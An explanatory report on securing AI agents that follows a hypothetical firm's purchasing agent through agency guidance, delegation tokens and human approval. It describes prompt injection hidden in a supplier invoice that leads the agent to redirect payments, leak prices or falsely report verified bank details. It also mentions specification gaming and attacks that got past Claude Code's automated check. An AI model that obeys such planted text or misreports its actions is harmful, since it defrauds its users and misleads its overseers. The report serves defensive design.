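Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over an agent. Deployers can run a high-risk agent in a separate environment with no route to unrelated systems, and the agencies add that the agent should not be able to write to the logs. The UK's NCSC repeated part of this advice in August, urging organisations to use sandboxing and tight access controls for autonomous agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

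### The purchasing agent before and after

Suppose the furniture firm set up its agent in a hurry, using the office manager's log-ins. Here is how its permissions might change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in | The office manager's, with no expiry | Its own, with payment rights that expire after each order |
| Email | Read every mailbox, write to anyone | Read the purchasing mailbox, write to the office manager and to supplier addresses on file |
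| Supplier file | Read and edit | Read only |
| Payments | Any account, up to £2,000 | Accounts in the supplier file, for the amount of a delivered order, up to £2,000 |
| Tools | Everything the software company offers, including a browser | Nine functions, in checked versions |
| Permission check | When the agent starts | At every call |

With the new permissions, ordinary code blocks payments to the attacker's account, but the attacker can still do harm. The agent is allowed to email suppliers at their usual addresses, and the attacker is reading the timber merchant's mail, so the hidden text could make the agent send other suppliers' prices to the merchant's address. Splitting up the agent would reduce this risk if the part that writes emails had access to only one supplier's records at a time. The hidden text could also make the agent reject genuine invoices, perhaps for long enough that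 a supplier stops delivering.

Or the agent could tell the office manager that the merchant has changed banks, and say it has verified the new details. In a similar example from Sotiropoulos, a finance employee approves a fraudulent supplier payment because an AI assistant reports that policy requirements "were verified". The furniture firm would be safe only if the office manager phoned the merchant before editing the file.

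### Should agents do only low-risk tasks?

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They do not define "low-risk", but they tell deployers to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web version of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still opens by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The agencies are therefore advising against uses that they know are already happening, some presumably in organisations they advise. This suggests that many readers will need help with agents that already do riskier work.

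The recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks is harder to reconcile with the agencies' advice on deployment. They tell deployers to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. In their conclusion, they write of "beginning with" low-risk tasks. The most sensible reading is that agents should start with low-risk tasks and that people may later extend their work, but the agents may never do so themselves. The design advice fits this reading, since the agencies ask developers to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot progress to riskier ones autonomously.

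The agencies say deployers should use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's work. But they also write that gaps in existing evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A deployer that took both statements literally would hardly ever give an agent more to do. This is the best argument for the strict reading, because it is reasonable to limit agents to low-stakes work when nobody can measure the risk well.

 

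Risk also depends heavily on the access that comes with a task. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent given the routine job of installing patches could also delete firewall logs. Another of their examples is a calendar assistant, a seemingly harmless tool that becomes risky if it can read everyone's meetings.

The agencies say suitable tasks should be repetitive and well defined. Paying a £640 packaging bill is both, but the firm may never recover money that goes to a thief, so the task is hard to call low-risk under the original permissions. The firm could make a decent case that it is low-risk under the reworked permissions, because the worst outcomes are then a leaked price list and some angry suppliers. Deployers would do better to judge an agent by the most harmful thing its permissions allow than by the task it is assigned.

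### How much access firms grant

Surveys from 2026 suggest that few firms restrict agents this carefully. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported by Zorz, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says organisations don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

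*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a smaller survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Of these, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up agents with least privilege, and only 34.2% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted. The survey also found that about 30% of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and that many of those agents kept their log-ins and access.

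Only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials, as the furniture firm's agent did before the changes. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

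The survey of 202 leaders was commissioned by Cequence, a security company with an interest in figures like these. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as least privilege. Still, the 94% and 32.7% figures come from the same people, and the gap between them is a good reason to check the settings of a firm's agents before accepting its assurance about them.

Stein examined 177,436 tools and estimated their use from download counts, not from people's opinions of their own firms. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the tools served software development, and a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool, so the figures are better evidence of the general trend than of what happens in purchasing departments.

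The recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks probably has little effect on firms that have already given them riskier work. Tightening permissions requires less change from these firms, because the agent can keep doing the same work.

### How voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight

In their disclaimer, the six agencies describe the guidance as general material that readers should not treat as legal advice, and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

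Official security guidance can gain force when a customer writes its controls into a contract or a government requires them of its suppliers. Where a law demands "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, a regulator can also look at what official bodies were recommending at the time. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to build "defensible records" of how they reduced the risks.

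Guidance can also influence the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a business sued for negligence. Courts in common-law countries such as the UK and the US ask what a reasonable business would have done. Official advice published before the loss is evidence of what such a business could have known, but it is not conclusive.

A defendant who cites the surveys to show that hardly anyone follows the advice could still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most owners did not supply radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

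Some parts of the guidance would work better than others as a legal standard. "Low-risk" is too vague, and a defendant could easily respond by citing the agencies' own advice on expanding autonomy. A rule that software must check permissions at every call is more specific, and an expert can establish afterwards whether the software did so. The claimant would usually also have to show that the missing control would have prevented the loss. This is easy to show for a limit on recipients in the example of the timber merchant's invoice. It is less clear who should have set that limit, because the agencies direct their advice on least privilege at developers, vendors and operators alike.

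## Agent identity, delegated authority and technical standards

The furniture maker first set up its purchasing agent with the office manager's log-ins. When the bank received the instruction to pay £640 for packaging, it could not tell whether the agent or the office manager had sent it. The bank also could not know about the agent's limit of £2,000 per payment, because that limit existed only in the software company's code. To cut the agent off from the bank, the firm would have to change the password, which would lock out the office manager too.

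Giving passwords to AI agents has quickly become common, according to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, even though security staff have long told people not to share them. Sharing passwords undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. If an agent uses an office manager's password to make a payment that goes wrong, the bank's log will show the manager's name.

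Other shortcuts have similar effects. An API key, roughly a password for programs, gives anyone who has a copy broad access to a service. An agent that runs under an employee's account on the employee's computer can do whatever the employee can. Some agents operate websites through a browser, so they look like ordinary customers to the site. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead.

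### How a delegation credential works

Many services already let one program use another without a password. When someone allows a scheduling app to read their calendar, the calendar service gives the app a token, a piece of data that permits some actions and not others. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and a companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds proof of who the person is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending both to agents, so that the new credentials work with existing internet infrastructure.

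The standards need some adapting for agents. OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one program then calls one service. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on agent standards and the gaps in them, argues that firms that apply OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the person's token or giving it a broad API key.

At the furniture firm, an adapted version might work like this:

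1. The office manager signs in to the firm's identity service, which confirms who is granting the authority.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a cryptographic key that no other program holds. SPIFFE, an open framework for giving identities to programs, is one way to issue it.
3. The office manager approves what the agent may do. For each order, the identity service issues a token that contains the limits.
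4. The agent sends the token to the bank with its payment request. The bank checks that the token is genuine, that the request is within its limits and that the sender holds the agent's key.
5. If the office manager withdraws the authority, the identity service stops issuing tokens and marks the existing ones as revoked.

The token for the packaging order might contain the following.

| Field | Value |
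|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The office manager |
| Who is acting | The purchasing agent |
| Which service | The bank's payment service |
| What it permits | One payment of £640 to the packaging supplier |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue |

The first two rows distinguish delegation from impersonation. The token names both the person and the agent, so an auditor can connect them from the first step. The fourth row is more detailed than a traditional OAuth permission, which might just be "payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows this detail, but the bank would still need software to read and enforce the permission.

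The bank checks the agent's key because anyone who has an ordinary token can use it, including a thief who finds one in a log file. Another OAuth extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties the token to a key that the thief does not have.

Revoking an agent's permission may not take effect immediately. A bank can often check a token's signature without contacting the identity service, but then it will not learn that the office manager has withdrawn permission. To reduce this risk, the bank can check with the identity service at every call, or the firm can use tokens that expire quickly. With the token above, the agent could still make the payment up to 15 minutes after issue, even if the manager had withdrawn permission. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for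 federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, and give recommendations to government agencies and cloud providers.

"The purchasing agent" is also an ambiguous identifier. It could mean the software company's product, the furniture firm's copy of it, or the single run that handled Tuesday's invoices. Someone investigating the timber merchant fraud would want to identify the run, because the model read the hidden text during it. A bank that learned of a flaw in the product would want to block every customer's copy. An identifier probably needs to include the product, the copy and the run. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks which details an agent's identity must include and whether they should be fixed or change with the task. It is a request for comments and leaves both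 questions open.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the software company splits its product into an invoice agent and a payment agent. The office manager allows the invoice agent to read purchase orders and pay suppliers on file up to £2,000 at a time. When a £780 invoice for hinges arrives, the invoice agent sends the payment agent a request to pay it.

The easiest method is for the invoice agent to give the payment agent its own token. The payment agent only needs to make one payment of £780, but the token lets it read every purchase order and pay any supplier on file up to £2,000. The bank's records also show the invoice agent, not the payment agent, as having made the payment.

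The payment agent could instead use its own standing access to the bank. Its request would then omit the office manager's name and limit, and the bank would see only a payment agent with broad rights. This recreates the confused deputy problem, because any agent that can message the payment agent can get it to spend the firm's money.

Exchanging the token avoids both problems. The invoice agent sends its token to the identity service, which issues a new one. The new token names the office manager and both agents, and permits only the £780 payment. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, would prohibit agents from passing on more permissions than they hold and require systems to validate the whole chain of delegation.

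That rule still leaves gaps. An agent could pass on all of its own permissions without breaking it. And if the office manager had set a limit of £2,000 a day, the invoice agent could pass the full limit to each of three payment agents. No single token would exceed the limit, but together the three agents could spend £6,000 a day. To prevent this, the bank or the identity service would have to keep a running total.

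Authority is harder to verify when a chain crosses company boundaries. If the hinges come from Germany, the payment agent might ask a currency broker's agent to buy the euros. The broker would have to recognise the furniture firm's identity service and understand its tokens before it could confirm that the office manager had authorised the purchase. In April 2026 *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to a person. A specification in development, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry details of the authorisation along the chain and help narrow the rights at each step. For now, the broker would probably have to rely on its contract with whoever sent the request.

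### What a valid token does not prove

Credentials of this kind would not necessarily have stopped the timber merchant fraud. An agent with its own identity could request a token to pay the £1,480 invoice. If the model took the account number from the invoice, the identity service would issue a valid token for a payment to the thief, and the bank would confirm that the token was genuine and pay. The token would prove that the office manager had authorised the agent, but not that anyone at the firm had given the instruction to use that account.

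The account number in the token therefore still has to come from the supplier file. Even then, hidden text can cause the agent to misuse the other permissions its tokens grant. A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

Booth and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate topic from authorisation. They ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a model that has followed an attacker's text could give a false account of why it is making a payment. Their proposal to track where prompts and other inputs came from is more promising. Software could then refuse a payment because the account number came from an email, much as CaMeL does.

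An attacker might also get around the token. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has a feature for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature to request sensitive information, but that advice would not stop an attacker.

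### The privacy cost

If a consumer's personal AI agent gives every service the same identifier, a pharmacy, a mortgage broker and a divorce lawyer could compare records and find that they share a client. People can browse many shops without giving a name. A rule that agents must always identify their users would remove that anonymity for anyone who sends an agent instead.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that a service needs to know that somebody authorised the agent, but often does not need the person's name. OpenID Connect already lets an identity service give each website a different pseudonym for the same person, so the websites cannot match their records by identifier alone. The identity service could still reveal the name in a fraud investigation. Letting an agent impersonate a user by logging in with their password also exposes private information, since the agent can read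 everything in the account.

This answer works well for websites but less well for the identity service, which may see every service that a person's agent visits. It also conflicts with the aim of tracing every chain back to a person, because each service that can do so learns something about that person. The furniture firm loses little privacy, because its bank and suppliers already know who it is. For consumers, it seems reasonable to require identification when an agent pays or signs a contract, and to let it read a price list anonymously.

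### The US standards programme

NIST began three pieces of work on agents in early 2026, all of them voluntary for companies. The first came from CAISI, which was formerly the AI Safety Institute, as FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* notes. On 8 January it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which names three kinds of threat:

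- Attackers can expose a model to hostile data, either in training or in use. Indirect prompt injection is an example.
- Someone can deliberately build a backdoor into a model.
- A model that nobody has compromised can still behave harmfully, for example through specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose. The purchasing agent might clear its backlog by marking unpaid invoices as paid.

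CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. It asked how to undo an agent's unwanted actions, how to manage an agent's dealings with other agents and with people who are not its users, what model developers could disclose to the companies that build on their models, and whether monitoring creates legal or privacy problems. Comments closed on 9 March, and NIST says in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that it will use them for voluntary guidelines and further research. In its response, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that users and agents expect finer control from identity systems than organisations have put in place.

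In February CAISI launched a broader programme, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), with three pillars. For the first, industry-led standards, NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and works with other US agencies to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. For the second, community-led protocols, it tries to remove barriers to agents working together, while the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software and its security. The third is research on agent identity and security evaluations, and builds on CAISI's earlier measurements of how often hijacking succeeds. The initiative also aims to cement "U.S. dominance" in the technology, which may make other countries less willing to adopt the results.

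The third piece of work is the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published on 5 February by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The proposed project would cover how to tell agents from people, control what agents can access, link them to the users who delegate to them, log their actions and track their inputs. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP.

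All the suggested examples are agents inside an organisation, doing office work, security or software development. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The eventual guide could therefore help the furniture firm set up its own agent, but it would be much less useful to a bank that receives requests from thousands of customers' agents.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November. The centre has since published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub. It invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The August post on password sharing also drew on the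 responses, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. The November programme entry still described the demonstration project as "planned", so the practice guide will probably not appear soon.

### Other standards bodies

Much of the technical detail comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body, and the OpenID Foundation. The Task Force maintains OAuth and is developing Transaction Tokens. Its work on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments concerns programs that operate across several systems. The OpenID Foundation has written AuthZEN, a shared method for services to check with a separate program whether to allow a request. AuthZEN would make it easier to check permissions at every call, as the six cyber agencies recommend.

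At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act. The request covers areas such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but not a format for delegation credentials. European firms will probably use the same OAuth extensions as American ones.

Progress on agent identity is slowest for consumers. A shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

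## Human approval and supervision

A valid token does not prove that anyone at the furniture firm wanted a particular payment, so the obvious remedy is to have a person check. Many rules and frameworks call for human oversight, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires it for high-risk AI systems. How much a check helps depends largely on how often the software requests approval and what it shows the reviewer.

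### Before, during and after an action

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work later and undo mistakes.

The furniture firm requires prior approval for payments above £2,000. The software has to show the office manager what the agent is about to do and hold the tool call until she or he decides. It also has to stop the agent from getting the same result another way, such as by splitting a £3,000 payment in two. The office manager has to be reachable, understand the request and feel free to refuse it. If the screen shows only a supplier's name and an amount, even a careful person could approve a payment to a thief's account.

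With live monitoring, the agent keeps working unless someone steps in. It has to report its steps in a form a person can follow, and it has to stop cleanly. If the office manager interrupts it after it pays the packaging supplier but before it updates the ledger, the invoice will still look unpaid and the agent may pay it again. The person also has to be watching at the right moment and recognise trouble quickly, which is more realistic for a programming job that runs for an hour than for an invoice that takes a minute.

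Reviewing an agent's actions afterward doesn't slow the agent down, but it requires a complete record that the agent cannot edit, and actions that somebody can reverse. An office manager can correct a wrong ledger entry on Friday, but money sent to a thief on Monday is probably gone. The reviewer also needs a fixed time to check the record, because nothing else prompts anyone to look.

### Singapore's framework

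Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives some of the most detailed official advice on supervising agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry (MDDI) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents in its press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated the framework again on 5 June. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the legal news site Conventus Law notes.

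The framework has four dimensions:

- "Assess and bound the risks upfront" asks firms whether a task suits an agent at all. They should weigh how much harm an error could do and how likely one is, then limit the agent's tools and autonomy and give it its own identity.
- "Make humans meaningfully accountable" asks firms to divide responsibility among executives, product teams, security staff and users, to settle obligations with outside suppliers in contracts, and to design human oversight that keeps working over time.
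- "Implement technical controls and processes" covers testing before launch, gradual release and continuous monitoring. IMDA prefers fixed rules in software to instructions in a prompt, which a model may ignore.
- "Enable end-user responsibility" asks firms to tell people what an agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should also get training.

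IMDA revised the text after feedback from more than 60 companies. For supervision, the main addition in version 1.5 is advice to measure how often people overrule agents and how quickly they respond. The new version also covers risks that arise when several agents interact, and it adds factors for firms to consider, including how complex a system is and whether an outside company runs it. It distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them. Other additions include case studies from businesses and government, and advice on reviewing changes to a running system and on the danger that employees will no longer know how to do the work when the agent is unavailable.

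### Choosing which actions need approval

IMDA suggests approval points for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a request for approval, for instance when an agent opens a database outside its normal work. Users may add their own limits, such as a purchase price above which the agent must ask.

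Taken literally, the advice on irreversible actions would require the office manager to approve every payment and every email to a supplier, so the agent would save the firm little work. But IMDA also describes as acceptable an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The furniture firm's £2,000 limit fits this arrangement. IMDA offers its list as examples, so firms have to decide for themselves which actions need approval.

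Following the advice on unusual behaviour would protect the furniture firm better than a lower spending limit. Ordinary code could send the office manager an approval request for any payment, however small, whose bank details differ from those in the supplier file. This check would have flagged the timber merchant's fraudulent invoice, and it would flag few genuine ones.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A yes-or-no button is enough for approving access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit an agent's plan. For high-risk actions, a firm can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or rejecting them.

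### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before. After 200 correct invoices, the office manager has good reason to expect the next to be correct and may stop checking the account number. IMDA considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. It also warns of alert fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop paying attention to them.

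IMDA's main answer is to audit the reviewers. A low override rate, meaning that people rarely reject or change what the agent proposes, may signal rubber-stamping. Very fast responses may signal bias or tiredness. Firms can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the others'. Reviewers should know how agents commonly fail and have the expertise to judge the work. IMDA gives the example of a person who has an agent write software but cannot program, and so may lack that expertise.

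IMDA wants automated monitoring alongside the human reviewers, and it advises firms to deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 99% of the agent's payments are correct, a careful office manager will reject about 1% of them, but so will a manager who rejects 1% at random. To tell the two apart, the firm would need to know how many of the approved payments were wrong, and it relies on the manager to find that out.

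### CodeBuddy and GovTech

Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use its programming agent, CodeBuddy, which can write, test and deploy software. According to IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy may read files freely but needs approval to change them, and each approval lasts for one session. It also needs approval to make web requests and run operating system commands. Approval for a command can be permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again.

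Users can relax the settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, to reduce alert fatigue. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it explains a dense line of code by saying that the agent will back up a database without modifying it.

Such explanations help only if they are true. When Anthropic designed an automated check for its programming agent, Claude Code, it withheld the agent's messages from the check so that they could not lead to a bad decision. Such messages can also mislead a human reviewer. At the furniture firm, ordinary code should therefore fill in the important parts of an approval request, including the account number and whether it is on file, and the model should not be able to change them.

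GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, gave its employees two programming agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the agents worked only on lower-risk systems and could not connect to outside tools through MCP. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved MCP servers. By the time of IMDA's update, GovTech was beginning a second phase that would extend the agents to developers in other agencies, and later to contractors.

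During the first phase, GovTech found that it needed to reduce the mental load on people approving commands. It let them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer with limited permissions, where some commands need no approval because they can do less damage.

### What gets past a reviewer

Suppose a share q of an agent's harmful actions reaches a reviewer, who stops a share c of those. The reviewer then stops qc of all harmful actions, and 1 − qc gets through. If q = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the reviewer stops 72% and 28% gets through. Even if the reviewer stopped every harmful action they saw, 10% would still get through because those actions never reach review.

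A firm might respond by requiring more approvals, which raises q but can lower c. Say the office manager has an hour a day for approvals. Ten requests get six minutes each, enough time to phone a supplier, while 120 requests get 30 seconds each. If the added requests are nearly all harmless, the office manager also learns that "yes" is almost always the right answer.

| Approval policy | q | c | Harmful actions that get through |
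|---|---|---|---|
| Selected actions, attentive reviewer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% |
| Every action, reviewer just as attentive | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Every action, reviewer slightly less attentive | 1.0 | 0.72 | 28% |
| Every action, tired reviewer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

In this example, sending everything to the reviewer is an improvement only if c stays above 0.72.

An attacker can also lower q. The timber merchant's fraudulent invoice was below the approval limit, so q for that attack was zero. A firm that estimates q from its agent's honest mistakes will overestimate its protection against an attacker who knows or guesses the limit.

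### How people supervise agents in practice

A value of 0.8 for c may be too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers, whom a research company paid to do programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

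All 1,053 harmful commands reached a reviewer, so q was 1, but the testers caught 143 of them (13.6%) and let the other 86.4% through. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

Real users may do better than the testers, who had less to lose because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change. But a catch rate of 17% near the start of a session suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Asking for approval less often would not by itself bring c close to 0.8.

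In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This is little evidence of how carefully they review them, because most of the requests are probably safe. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude describes what it intends to do. Many of those rejections may concern taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people engage with some requests.

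Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off, so q for prior approval started at zero.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracks how users' supervision changes with experience. It draws on millions of interactions, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled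 in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. The study does not establish whether they supervise better or worse as a result. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

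Reviewers of finished work show a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects over about seven months in 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews chronologically into ten stages. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code by human programmers in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

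Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. The agents were updated during 2025, so their code may have improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. However, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which is evidence against that alternative. The change is also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same kind of data, estimates it at a quarter of a standard deviation, which may be too small to show up in the wording of reviewers' comments.

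One result from the study by Yu and colleagues casts doubt on IMDA's advice on response times. The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A firm that took slow responses as a sign of care would have been reassured, even though the code had probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue. Firms would need to record how long the reviewer had the request open.

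### Approval at machine speed

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each approval request can handle 180 an hour. If every tool call needed approval, an agent that makes one call per second would need 20 such reviewers working without a break.

Rathi (2026), the head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, told a conference of trading executives in February that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision" (*Renaissance at market speed*). Rathi added that people may not understand why a system made certain trades, and suggested setting guardrails beforehand, monitoring outcomes and being ready to respond during trading, and guarding afterwards against drift in a model's behaviour.

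Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in June. Her speech *Agents of change* called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions, and she thought that more sophisticated accountability rules might be needed. She raised the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

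These speeches create no duties, and they do not abandon human oversight. A week before Breeden spoke, Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, said that accountability must remain clear, with "the right human oversight". *Composing the future*, an FCA speech, calls a human in the loop "essential" because a machine may not recognise deceptive behaviour that an analyst would. The FCA's statements are compatible if the human supervises the trading system without having to approve each trade.

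The objection is strongest where a delay makes the action worthless, as when a price is no longer available by the time anyone can read the request. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The objection is weak for the furniture firm, which handles a few dozen invoices a week. Most of its suppliers would not notice if a payment waited until the afternoon.

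When agents act too fast or too often for a person to approve every action, a firm can decide which actions need approval based on the consequences of an error. Dayos, an automation company cited in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample later. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

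This approach depends on putting actions in the right group. Dayos treats password resets as low-severity and fully reversible, but an intruder who obtains a reset could copy confidential files before anyone reverses it, and the copying can't be undone. Like spending limits in tokens, the approval rules also need to account for totals.

Another answer is to make more actions reversible. Claude Code's automated check lets the agent edit files inside a project freely, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggests that regulators may give consumers rights to pause, reverse or cap an agent's activity, with cooling-off periods. The furniture firm could do something similar without a new law by holding the day's payments until five o'clock, when the office manager would check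 the list and release them. The manager would then approve payments only once a day, and no payments would go out if nobody checked the list.

Software can also do the first check and pass difficult cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that examines riskier actions before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the documents the agent has read, so text hidden in a document cannot reach it directly. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user. When no user is present, the program stops.

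In the experiment with paid testers, this automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the total to 89.6%. The check did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, missing 17%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also designed attacks to defeat the check, which got through 7% of the time after Anthropic had made improvements.

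Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A rule written on the assumption that a person approves each action would therefore already be wrong about how one widely used agent normally works.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though the human catch rate in the experiment was only 13.6%. But the testers were answering routine requests about code that was not theirs. An engineer who gets one request a week about a familiar system might do far better, though the experiment did not test this.

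A firm can test its own reviewers by repeating the experiment. Once a month, the furniture firm's software could show the office manager a fake request to pay a supplier at the wrong account, then discard the payment whether or not the manager approves it. Twelve tests a year would give only a rough estimate of c, but that would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% of bad payments from one who catches 14%.

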